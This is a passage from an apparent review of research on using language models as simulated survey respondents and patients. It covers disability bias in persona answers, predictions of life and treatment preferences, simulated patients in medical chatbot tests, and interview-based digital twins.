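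This could explain the posts, but perhaps not all the questionnaire answers. In the survey that Bombieri and Rospocher used, the general public's average life satisfaction was 5.96. Gemma 3's rating was well above that when it answered as an ordinary American and well below it, at 4.3, when it answered as a disabled American. Unless disabled Americans really rate their lives that low, the second rating was too low in absolute terms.

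Bombieri and colleagues suggest a separate cause for each tendency. Post-training discourages text that people might find offensive, which could make the posts upbeat, while the web text used in training often links disability with negative emotions. If so, the format of the task could determine which has more influence. A model writing an open post can keep to pleasant subjects, but a question about income requires an answer, and no income bracket is less offensive than another. Neither study included a model without post-training, so this explanation is untested.

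Fixed questions don't remove politeness either. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked* describes research in which models answered personality questionnaires in ways that make a person look good, as people often do. Questions about life satisfaction also have an answer that sounds best, yet the models gave disabled people lower scores. Open text isn't always flattering either. The magazine Amplitude reported on a study in which ChatGPT and Gemini depicted disabled people as having fewer favorable qualities and more limitations than others.

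The more important distinction may be how obvious a negative answer would look. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models can pass direct tests of social bias and still link groups with stereotypes, much like people who believe in equality but have subtle biases. An insulting self-portrait would be an obvious failure, whereas a tendency to choose a lower level of education from a list becomes visible only over hundreds of questionnaires. To test this, researchers could give both the self-portrait and the questionnaire to disabled people and to the same models before and after post-training.

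### Whether Reddit is a fair baseline

Whether the models' posts are too positive depends on whom we compare them with. People who post in a disability forum may be more distressed than disabled people in general, because someone whose week went well has less reason to ask strangers for help. Bombieri and colleagues note that the forums present themselves as places to share experiences and make friends, not specifically to complain, but a forum's stated purpose doesn't tell us who posts there.

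Even a moderate difference in how often people post can make depression look much more common than it is. Suppose that 20% of disabled people show signs of depression and that they post four times as often as the other 80%. If each person in the larger group writes one post, then among 100 people each group writes 80 posts. Half the posts would show signs of depression, close to the 47% on Reddit, although only a fifth of the people do. A model whose output matched Reddit exactly would then greatly overstate how common depression is among disabled people as a whole.

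The study has no matching sample of posts by people without disabilities, because they seldom mention not being disabled. We therefore can't tell how much of the distress is related to disability and how much is typical of people who seek advice on Reddit. The study also had to rely on users' unverified statements that they were disabled.

Surveys outside such forums also find high rates of distress in some groups. PR Newswire's *Adults with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities Face Critical Mental Health Care Gaps* (2026), a press release about an analysis of an American health survey, covers 44,478 adults. The 796 with intellectual or developmental disabilities were more than nine times as likely as the others to report a diagnosis of anxiety or depression. This result doesn't apply to blind or deaf people, and a person with a diagnosis can still write a cheerful post. But it makes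 the distress on Reddit unlikely to be due only to who posts there.

The depression result doesn't depend much on the baseline. GPT-4o-mini wrote 60 posts as a person with depression, and the program found no sign of depression in any of them. It is hard to imagine a representative group of 60 such people in which nobody showed signs of it, even though some would be well or would hide it when introducing themselves. But the program may have missed signs in the models' polished prose, and no disabled readers judged the posts, so even this result needs a check by people who know the condition.

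### Stories about people with intellectual disabilities

*Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities* (Coffey, Krahn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that admiration and low expectations often appear together. Special Olympics, the sports organization for people with intellectual disabilities, led the study with Oregon State University. The researchers had five models write short stories about everyday situations. The models wrote about 25,000 stories on activities such as crossing a street, going to a store or working at a job, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate*. Half were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis.

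Characters with intellectual disabilities had less say in decisions and more supervision in the stories, and they tended to be younger, even when the prompt gave no age. They were more often a source of inspiration, while other people in the stories hesitated to include them. Both patterns fit with low expectations, since a writer who finds it inspiring that a grown man buys his own groceries must have expected him not to manage it.

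Special Olympics' *Is AI Fair?* (2026) reports that stories about people with an intellectual disability were in some cases over 100 times more likely to have a paternalistic tone than stories about people with no diagnosis. Such a ratio can be large because the tone is very rare in stories about people with no diagnosis. If it appeared in one of every 1,000 of those stories and in one of every ten about people with an intellectual disability, the ratio would be 100, but 90% of the stories about people with an intellectual disability would not have it.

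GPT-4 Turbo analyzed the stories and was also one of the five models that wrote them, so its analysis may miss the same things the stories do. The comparison used two sets of generated stories and none written by people with intellectual disabilities. Some of these people do have a support worker who helps with shopping or decisions, and a story that shows this isn't wrong. Special Olympics objects that the models present dependence as typical, when many people with intellectual disabilities live independently, have jobs and own homes.

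These stories are about disabled people, and writing them is a different task from answering a survey as a disabled person. They still matter for silicon sampling, because a researcher who has a model invent profiles of people with intellectual disabilities may get a sample of childlike characters before the survey begins. Nyasha Derera, a Special Olympics athlete from Zimbabwe, told the organization that many people have experienced exclusion, but that there are also "powerful stories of inclusion" to tell.

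### Tests that assume a person without a disability

In the questionnaire study, the models never portrayed an unspecified American as disabled. Some of the tests that developers use to compare models contain the same assumption, that a person is not disabled unless described as such. *Common Sense or Ableism?* (Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 questions from each of three popular tests of common sense. One question asks what a person avoids by eating a light breakfast before work, and the official answer is "full stomach". For someone with long COVID, which often affects digestion, "indigestion" may be the better answer.

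Five of the researchers, who had autism, long COVID or impaired vision, marked questions whose official answer would be impossible or very unlikely for a person with one of those conditions. At least one researcher with the relevant condition marked about 15% of the questions. For each condition, the two researchers who had it both marked the same question in at most 2% of cases, so the 15% figure does not represent a consensus among people with the condition.

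Halevy and colleagues then told three models that the person in the question had one of the conditions and checked whether the answer changed where the insiders thought it should. Persona prompts require a similar ability. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rate on questions the insiders had marked and the success rate on the rest. Guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5, the newest of the three, scored between 34% and 55%, depending on the test and the condition. The highest score was 70%, for Llama 3.3 on social situations involving autistic people.

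The failure may partly reflect how it was measured, since a model can't consistently agree with insiders who disagree with each other. But the result gives researchers little reason to assume that adding "has long COVID" to a prompt will change a model's answers where having long COVID would change a person's.

### Which disabled people the evidence covers

"Disability" covers conditions that have little in common, and models make different mistakes about them. In Halevy and colleagues' tests, models most often failed autistic people on questions about social situations, and more often failed people with impaired vision or long COVID on questions about physical tasks. In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) asked 21 models practical questions with and without a mention of disability. The answers were more negative in tone and less accurate when the question mentioned a disability,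 and questions about hearing, speech and mobility disabilities were among the worst affected. One small Llama model recommended Braille and screen readers to people with hearing impairments.

Different terms for the same disability can also change what a model writes. *Human-Centered Disability Bias Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a project with three disability organizations, found an older language model highly sensitive to the terms used for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Bombieri and colleagues combined all six of their personas in most results, so we can't tell whether the models idealize blindness more than deafness or cerebral palsy. Wang and colleagues tested only one disability group besides people with impaired vision.

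Insiders can also be less representative than they seem. The researchers who judged questions about impaired vision in Halevy and colleagues' study could mostly correct their sight with glasses, so they lacked lived experience of blindness.

*The Personality Trap* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models deviate more when a persona combines traits that rarely occur together in real surveys. If a model typically portrays a disabled American as a White woman under 65, its answers may be especially unreliable when it is prompted to be a retired Black man who is deaf.

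The Reddit sample includes only people who write in English, use the site and choose to discuss their disability there. It includes no forum for intellectual disability or dementia, and people who can't type or need help to communicate are unlikely to appear in it. Older people are probably scarce too, although they make up more than two-fifths of disabled Americans. For many of these people, researchers would have to collect real answers for the first time before they could say in which direction a model errs.

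## Simulated patients' choices and the value of health

Health services need to know what people would give up for better health, for example whether patients would accept a shorter life in exchange for a milder treatment. A simulated respondent might reproduce these choices better than it describes life with a disability. A choice between two options leaves little room for stereotyped phrases or a cheerful ending, and researchers can compare it directly with the choices people make.

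### Choosing between two lives

The best evidence for simulation comes from a study of this kind. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and 2,907 Americans pairs of life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" A typical story was three to five paragraphs long and described one person's work, family, friendships and hobbies up to their death.

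A research assistant wrote 28 basic stories by early November 2022, before chatbots were widely available. The researchers then varied some details at random. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and household income ranged from two-thirds to four-thirds of a baseline for the occupation. In a quarter of the pairs, one story gained a sentence about hardship at work, and in an independently chosen quarter, one story gained a sentence saying that the person had been in good health before any final illness. This randomization allowed the researchers to estimate how much each detail mattered.

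The participants, recruited through Prolific in March and April 2025, each judged six pairs. Most came back about four weeks later to judge another set of six, including one pair they had already seen. The researchers excluded people who rushed or who failed checks for AI use, and weighted the rest to resemble American adults. GPT-5.4 then judged the same pairs, either replying with a single letter or reasoning first. The results hadn't been published, so it couldn't have learned them from its training text.

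| | Another person | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Agreement with that choice | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Correlation with its own repeated choice | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

People chose the two stories in a pair about equally often, so a correlation is the share of cases in which two answers agree minus the share in which they differ. Two people agree in 61% of cases and differ in 39%, which gives a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's answer is a better predictor of which life a random American would choose than another American's answer is.

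### Why the model beats another person

Abdel Haq and colleagues warn against concluding that the model knows our preferences better than we do. Another person is a poor guide to our preferences because people answer inconsistently and want different things, and neither reason has to do with knowledge.

The repeated pairs show how inconsistent people are. If a respondent gives their true preference with probability 1 − r and otherwise picks at random, their two answers to the same pair correlate at (1 − r)². The observed correlation is 0.49, which makes 1 − r about 0.70, so people behave as if they answered at random 30% of the time. The same calculation gives 9% for GPT-5.4 when it answers directly and 6% when it reasons first.

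If everyone had the same tastes, answers from two different people would correlate at 0.49, the same as repeated answers from one person. The actual correlation is 0.22 because tastes differ. With the noise removed, people split 80% to 20% on average between the two lives in a pair.

These estimates set a limit on how well the model could do if it always knew which life the majority preferred:

highest correlation = (1 − r for people) × (1 − r for the model) × (majority share − minority share)

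For direct answers, this limit is about 0.70 × 0.91 × 0.59, or 0.38. The model reached 0.33, or 86% of the limit, and with reasoning it reached 92%. Abdel Haq and colleagues interpret these percentages as the rate at which the model correctly infers what most people want. The estimates are imprecise, and the data are compatible with both a perfect score and a rate of about 65%. The calculation also treats every changed answer as noise, though some people may have changed their minds in four weeks.

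Much of the model's advantage therefore comes from consistently giving the majority's answer. This helps predict a typical choice but makes the model poor at simulating a population. Asked about the same pair twice, GPT-5.4 gives the same direct answer about 92% of the time, while two different people agree only 61% of the time. A hundred simulated respondents would leave out most of the 20% who would choose the other life.

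The researchers gave the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about topics such as risk, money and longevity. Neither addition meaningfully improved the results. The researchers suggest that the model may never have learned how such traits relate to preferences, because much of its training text contains little information about who wrote it.

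### Putting a price on longevity and good health

Researchers can also use the random details to work out how much income people would give up for something else, such as a longer life. They divide the effect of a longer life on people's choices by the effect of a higher income. Random answers weaken both effects equally, so the division also cancels out that weakening.

GPT-5.4's direct answers gave a longer life a value about 45% higher than people's answers did, and avoiding hardship at work a value about 31% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. After reasoning, the model's answers gave a longer life more than twice the human value, a statistically significant difference. So reasoning made the model better at predicting which story people would choose but worse at estimating what they would pay for a longer life. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that such trade-offs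 may depend more on feeling than on deliberation.

The model also matched people closely on the 28 basic stories, which differ in features ranging from family to cause of death. Its direct answers reproduced 84% of the variation in how much people valued these stories. But the order of the stories affected the model's direct answers five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Random ordering removes this bias from an average over thousands of pairs. A researcher asking about a single pair would need to ask in both orders.

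The sentence about good health moved GPT-5.4's choices 4.7 times as much as people's when the model answered directly, and 3.6 times as much when it reasoned first. If there is really a difference that large, it is a serious bias for anyone who wants to use the model in medicine, but the human effect is very uncertain. If we set the estimate for people to 1, its standard error is 1.37, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.7 and 3.7. The sentence may not have affected people's choices at all, or it may have affected them about as much as the model's. Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that the human answers are too noisy for a useful comparison.

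A larger sample would give a better estimate, but it wouldn't show how patients value health, because removing the sentence that describes a person as healthy doesn't turn the story into one about an ill person. The study also sampled the general public. Some participants must have had serious illnesses, but the comparison doesn't separate their answers from everyone else's. Most were choosing between lives they had only read about, much as members of the public do in a time trade-off interview. If the public misjudges life on dialysis, the predictions of a model that matches the public perfectly will contain the same error.

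Abdel Haq and colleagues present the method as a complement to surveys and recommend it for pilot studies. They also suggest using it for people whom researchers can't easily question, such as past generations or communities without internet access. The evidence for the second use is much weaker, because the study tested the model only on American adults and found no gain from describing the individual. Abdel Haq and colleagues leave open whether a prompt can bring out the preferences of a particular group. Smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, were worse even at predicting the preferences of the general public.

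### Predicting a patient's next choice

Two studies that bear more directly on patients use discrete choice experiments, which show how much weight people give to each feature of an option. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost to the patient. Given 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

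With only five earlier answers, the model was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Ten answers raised this to 64%, and adding more helped less. The model did better when the treatments were clearly different, as one would expect, since a patient with little preference between two treatments is hard for anyone to predict.

A 2026 study by the same group at Duke University, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, used choices between donor kidneys, such as one available soon and one that would work for longer but require a longer wait. GPT-4 predicted another choice correctly 75.5% of the time from one earlier choice and 80.0% from five. Its average confidence was close to its accuracy, at about 76 out of 100 after one example and 79 after five.

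The "patients" in both studies were artificial. For the cancer study, the researchers generated 50 of them from the answers of people who had had cancer. For the kidney study, they generated 605 from a mixed logit model, a statistical model they had fitted to real patients' choices. In its simplest form, such a model gives the probability that a patient chooses kidney A over kidney B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

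V_A is the value of kidney A to that patient. The program calculates it by multiplying each feature, such as years of good function, by the patient's weight for that feature and adding the results. "Mixed" means the weights differ between patients. The program draws a new set of weights for each artificial patient from the range found among real patients.

The formula limits how accurate any prediction can be. If kidney A is worth one unit more than kidney B, the patient chooses it 73% of the time, so even someone who knew the patient's weights exactly would be wrong in the other 27% of cases. If the difference is two units, the limit is 88%. Accuracy of 80% may therefore be close to the best possible or well below it, depending on how much the kidneys differ in value.

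The formula also makes the patients simpler than real ones. A real patient may refuse to consider cost at all, misread a question, or think of a brother's failed transplant. The artificial patients' choices differ only because of their weights and chance. GPT-4 can use a few examples to work out what such a formula favors, but that doesn't mean it will be right 80% of the time about people on a transplant list.

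It is also unclear how much GPT-4 learned about individuals. Almost everyone wants a kidney that arrives sooner and works longer, so a program that ignored the patient and applied the average weights to every pair might also have done well. Going from one example to five raised the score by only 4.5 percentage points, so general knowledge about kidneys may account for much of it. The team later described the patients' preferences in the cancer study as homogeneous, so that test provides little evidence about whether a model can tell one patient from another.

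*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested this more directly, but it asked respondents which of two people should receive a kidney, which is a moral judgment about others rather than a choice for themselves. Language models that saw 20 of a respondent's decisions predicted the rest hardly better than models that saw none. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions got 82% right when respondents had to choose, and 76% when they could also be undecided. The 20 decisions therefore contained enough information to predict the others, but the language models made little use of it. Someone who already has 20 of a patient's choices may do better with an ordinary statistical method.

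### Comparing the model with a relative

Predictions of this kind could matter most when patients are unconscious or have dementia and can't choose for themselves. Doctors then usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, but relatives are often wrong. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment wishes correctly 68% of the time.

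In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized patient preference predictor, a language model trained on a patient's own writing and past decisions. A doctor could consult it alongside the family or when there is no family to ask. Cheng and colleagues call GPT-4's 70% accuracy on the cancer choices comparable to that of surrogates. An earlier conference abstract on the cancer data, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), said that GPT-4 did better than caregivers, whose typical accuracy it put at 50%. How GPT-4 compares with relatives therefore depends on which figure for relatives' accuracy one accepts.

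Neither figure allows a fair comparison between relatives and GPT-4. The percentage of correct predictions depends on the questions. If nine in ten patients refuse a certain operation, a relative who always answers "no" will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. Relatives in the studies behind the 68% also predicted the wishes of real people, while GPT-4 predicted the choices of artificial patients after seeing more than two dozen of their answers to very similar questions. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to give the relative and the model the same patient, questions and information.

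The conference abstract also reports that GPT-4's predictions followed expected utility theory whether the prompt cast the model as an assistant or as a patient. In this theory, a person weighs each outcome by its probability. Real patients often depart from the theory, for example by giving a small chance of a cure more weight than its probability justifies, so at least in this respect the patient prompt didn't make the model's predictions match how patients choose.

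A predictor trained on what someone chose or wrote while healthy may accurately reproduce their fears about an illness but still be wrong about what they would want once they had adapted to it, as the dialysis patients in the mood study had.

### Simulated patients who read too well

Developers also use simulated patients to test medical chatbots, since real volunteers cost money and take time. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) checked whether these tests predict what happens when real people use the chatbots. They gave 1,298 British adults everyday medical scenarios and asked what care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. Some participants consulted one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly the internet. The researchers then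 repeated the chatbot conversations with GPT-4o playing the patient.

| | People using a chatbot | Simulated patients using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right level of care | at most 44% | 57% |
| Named a relevant condition | at most 35% | 61% |

The people with chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing care, and were worse at naming conditions. A developer who relied on the simulated patients would have thought the product much more useful than it was.

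The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. For each chatbot, Bean and colleagues compared the scores of real and simulated patients across the ten scenarios. When simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing care. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

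The weak relationship for care is partly due to how extreme the simulated scores were. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Human scores varied less from one scenario to another, so the slope would be well below 1 even if both groups found the same scenarios hard. This doesn't explain the lack of a relationship for conditions. The all-or-nothing scores are also a failure of the simulation, because real people with the same symptoms and the same chatbot made different decisions.

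In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the human participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed. Participants also ignored correct suggestions. The simulated patients seem not to have reproduced this behavior. Their prompt said they had no medical knowledge and should use lay language, which changes their vocabulary but doesn't make them forget to mention a symptom. The human participants were healthy volunteers acting out a scenario, and the chatbots date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for sick people or current models.

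In October 2026, Ma, Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem with newer models. Their paper, *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, tested whether models can predict how well people understand the documents that hospitals give patients when they leave. They recruited 99 Americans through Prolific to read three of four real summaries and answer ten questions about each. Eight questions were about information, such as whether the summary gave a diagnosis, and two were about how clear or difficult the reader found it. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered as people who differed in education, gender and history of medical visits.

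All four models' answers were closer to people's on information than on clarity. Their answers on clarity also clustered on one or two neighboring options. For one long and difficult summary, 23% of people's answers to the two clarity questions were the third or fourth option. The two models that the researchers tested more closely never chose those options, even when they reasoned first.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated how much information readers would find in the summaries and underestimated how clear less-educated readers would find them. On three summaries, it almost always answered that certain facts were there, while 54% to 87% of people said that the summary didn't provide them. Participants without a college degree most often called three of the four summaries "very clear", but the model, answering as such a person, chose a less favorable option. It seems to have associated low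 education with confusion.

Patients can call a summary clear without understanding it, so the participants' confidence doesn't prove that the summaries were good. But a hospital that used simulated patients to learn how real patients feel about a document would get the wrong answer, and the answer would be most misleading about the readers the hospital should worry about most.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the model finds information that ordinary readers miss. They also blame the prompt, which required a single-letter answer, so the only way to express doubt was to choose "I don't know". A very capable model may have trouble imitating readers who overlook things, but it doesn't have to. On the four questions about whether the summary gave particular facts, Sonnet's most common answer matched people's 24% of the time, and Opus 4.6's did 83% of the time. Switching between these two models,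 both from the same company, made more difference than most prompt changes have made elsewhere.

The participants in this study, too, were asked to imagine being patients. Only one was 65 or older, while many people who receive such summaries are old and all have just been ill. So the study measures how well a model predicts healthy volunteers, and the model's accuracy for patients leaving intensive care remains unknown.

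### Uneven predictions across groups and countries

The accuracy of predicted health decisions also varies with the date and the group. Khaokaew, Salim and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making*, prompted four small open models to answer as Americans with various demographic profiles, at four points in 2020, whether they would accept a coronavirus vaccine. In the real survey, about a quarter of people were unwilling early in the year and over 40% by late summer. Llama 3's estimate matched the first figure but was too low later. Ministral's was much too high at first and came closest at the end. A researcher who checked either model at only one date could have misjudged its accuracy. Most of the models also understated the differences between racial groups.

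The largest test of this kind, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), used survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries. Four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3) predicted each person's life satisfaction from facts such as income, health, education and country. Their average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression.

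The regression had an advantage because it was trained on other people's answers to the same survey. Where no such survey exists, a model that is wrong by 1.6 points may be the best available. But all the models did worst on people with low life satisfaction, whom a health service would most want to identify.

The models also did worse in poorer countries with less internet access. After accounting for people's circumstances, the survey still showed large differences between countries, from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models mostly predicted differences of half a point or less. They missed the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and predicted only slightly below-average satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. The prompt named the country, but the models made little use of it.

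The most important result for health is that all four models exaggerated how much poor health lowers life satisfaction. The human answers here do include those of people in poor health rating their own lives, and these people were less satisfied than healthy people, but by less than the models predicted. People who imagine an illness they don't have make the same kind of error. The models also exaggerated the effect of unemployment, so they may overstate the harm of any well-known misfortune, not just illness.

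People in the survey rated both their health and their satisfaction, and someone in a gloomy mood may give low ratings to both. This would make poor health look more damaging than it is. The models predicted an even larger effect than the survey showed, so this possible bias probably strengthens the finding that they overestimate the damage.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues think that models rely on how closely words are associated in text. To test this, they gave the models invented research papers claiming that, for example, hearing unicorn voices raises life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion lowers it. They then asked the models to predict the life satisfaction of people whose descriptions fell at five points between the two. Three of the models' predictions changed smoothly across these points, and the direction reversed when the papers made the opposite claim. Claude's predictions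 changed much less.

The experiment shows that the models extend a pattern to similar descriptions. It doesn't show that they lack understanding, because a person who knew nothing else about unicorns and dinosaurs might reasonably do the same. The explanation could still apply to illness, since if most writing about a disease focuses on suffering, a model that follows the associations in that writing will predict that people with the disease are unhappy.

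### No comparison with both patients and the public

No published study appears to compare a language model's valuations of health states with those of both patients and the public. Abdel Haq and colleagues measured trade-offs, but only among the public. The Duke team started from real patients' choices, but replaced the patients with a formula and had no public group. The life satisfaction study included people in poor health, but a satisfaction rating doesn't show how many years of life someone would give up to be well.

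Other work on health data has similar gaps. *Validating the use of large language models*, from the consultancy Symmetron, examined whether a model can generate patient-level data for decisions about which treatments to fund, but the data it had to imitate came from a computer simulation. *Estimation of IPSS and OABSS scores using ChatGPT-4o*, a Korean study, compared the model's estimates of real patients' urinary symptoms with the patients' own reports. On one scale, the model's average was 11.2 and the patients' was 13.6, so the model underestimated their reported symptoms. On the other, the averages were almost the same. Symptom scores measure how bad a problem is rather than how much it matters to the person who has it, but the result is a reason not to assume that models always exaggerate illness.

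For some conditions, researchers have already collected values from both patients and the public. *A scoping review to create a framework*, which covers questionnaires designed for particular diseases, counted 25 whose values came from the public and 13 whose values came from patients. Where both groups had valued the health descriptions in the same questionnaire, as with one for multiple sclerosis, patients gave significantly higher values. A researcher could give a model the same descriptions and check whether its values were closer to the patients' or the public's.

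## Simulations built from, or corrected by, real people's answers

When a persona prompt contains only a label or a short profile, the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about the group. One remedy is to give the model much more of the real person's own words and answers. Another is to measure the error in the simulated answers using a few real people's answers, then subtract it. Both need real people to take part, so they are worth using only if they reduce the number of people or questions a study needs.

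### Agents built from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried the first remedy on a large scale. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. It asked for their life stories and their views on subjects such as policing, and it added follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's whole transcript into GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to imitate them.

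The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. They matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time, while the simulations matched the participants' answers 68.85% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the simulations' rate by the participants' own to get a normalized accuracy of 0.85. Simulations that received only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

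The model's normalized accuracy was 85%, but it got 69% of the answers right, and many of those were easy. In a later revision of the paper, Park and colleagues dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, reran the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, and compared them with a program that always gives the sample's most common answer.

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
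|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

A program given no information about the individual scores 75% on this measure, and demographics add about one point. The interview closes half of the gap between the score from always choosing the most common answer and the rate at which people match their own answers. The interview and survey answers together close two-thirds of it. These gains are much larger than the usual effect of changing the prompt format.

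The richer prompts also reduced several of the failures described earlier. The spread of answers rose from 70% of the real spread to 87%. Simulations based on demographics agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular more often (75%) than with the person they stood for (61%). With the interview and survey answers, they agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the simulation of nobody in particular (64%). But the simulations still exaggerated the effects of five experiments by a median factor of 4.9, down from 8.2, and the extra material did not improve predictions of how people would play economic games for real money.

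The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups shrank from 7.9 percentage points to 5.2 with the full material, and the gap between levels of education shrank from 6.9 to 2.7. The gap by religious attendance grew. The 2024 version reported that interviews reduced the gap between racial groups, but in the revision that gap was 1.8 points larger with the interview alone than with demographics. None of these comparisons was by disability.

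Three of the researchers later founded Simile, the company behind CVS Health's simulated customers, and another holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper after it was founded. The study is also weak support for the CVS product because the CVS data contain only about seven answers per person, far less than a two-hour interview provides.

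### Why a longer description often adds little

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from a detailed record of one real person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, examined whether such twins capture what distinguishes one person from another. Suppose people's answers to a question average 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and one woman answers 85, a deviation of 25. A model that predicts 60 for everybody can look accurate overall because most deviations are small, but its prediction doesn't reflect how she differs from the average.

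Some of a respondent's deviation would disappear if someone asked her again, some may reflect a habit of giving high answers to everything, and the rest is her view of that particular question. Ahn and colleagues could separate these parts because one of their four public data sets, Twin-2K-500, covers about 2,000 Americans who answered some of the same questions twice.

| Part of the variation in people's deviations | Share |
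|---|---|
| Stable views on particular questions | 54.8% |
| Stable tendency to answer high or low overall | 6.4% |
| Changes between the two occasions | 38.8% |

The twins recovered about 10% of the first part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Most of what the twins missed was therefore stable and predictable, so people's inconsistency can't be the main explanation. In all four data sets, the average of other people's answers predicted a person's answers better than the simulation did, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In Twin-2K-500, the simulation reached 89% of people's own consistency, while that average reached almost 93%.

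More detailed personas helped only a little. In later studies with people from the same pool, an empty persona explained 0.1% of the variation in deviations, demographics 2.2%, and a full record of the person's earlier survey answers 4.4%. A simple regression that used the same records, but was also trained on other participants' answers to the question, explained 9%. The records therefore contained information that the model didn't use. Training the model on human answers widened the spread of its answers from 63% of the real spread to 93%, but the model assigned the added variety to the wrong people and recovered less of people's views on particular questions than before.

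The comparison with the average is somewhat unfair to the models, because calculating the average requires other people's answers to the question the researcher wants to ask. A researcher without those answers may find the model's guess useful, and the models did predict fairly well which questions would get high answers. This supports using the simulation to estimate the average answer, but not to reproduce a particular person's answers.

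Park and colleagues' simulations did beat the most common answer by a wide margin, most likely because their interviews were more relevant to the questions. Participants had stated the answer outright in the interview for about one survey question in ten, and for about four in ten the interview gave the model a basis for inferring it. For example, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. Ahn and colleagues found the same dependence on subject matter. The twins' recovery of people's particular views accounted for 13.4% of the variation on policy questions, but only 0.4% on the others. An hour of conversation about a blind man's childhood and politics may therefore be of little help in predicting how he would rate a new screen reader.

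### Simple methods as competitors

In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey in Taiwan, and had them predict that person's answers to 14 other questions. The best model was right 52.1% of the time without seeing how anyone else had answered those 14 questions. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 46.6% of the time, and a standard statistical program trained on about 960 respondents was right 58.3% of the time.

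The prompt included the overall distribution of answers to each target question, so the model's 5.5-point advantage over always guessing the most common answer is the better measure of what it inferred about individuals. Accuracy ranged from 67% on which party would best improve welfare, which follows closely from party loyalty, to 23% on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China. The Taiwan question had eleven possible answers, which makes an exact match harder, but the trained program still got 56% right. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on such a sensitive subject.

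Chen, Zhu and Zheng, whose benchmark showed how strongly models tie opinions to identity, also compared the models with a lookup table that returns the usual answer for people with the same demographics. The models at best equaled the table on the American survey and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it on the international one. When the task was to find the group most in favor of something, they picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. A charity that used them to decide which patients most wanted a service could easily offer it to the wrong people. The benchmark used only demographic prompts, so these results don't count against simulations built from interviews.

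Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested whether simulated answers show the same patterns as real ones. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, taken from a 68-question survey of 263 people on attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. A combined score measured how well each model reproduced features such as the distribution of answers and the correlations between them. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical method that generates artificial answers from patterns in other employees' data, without a language model, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89.

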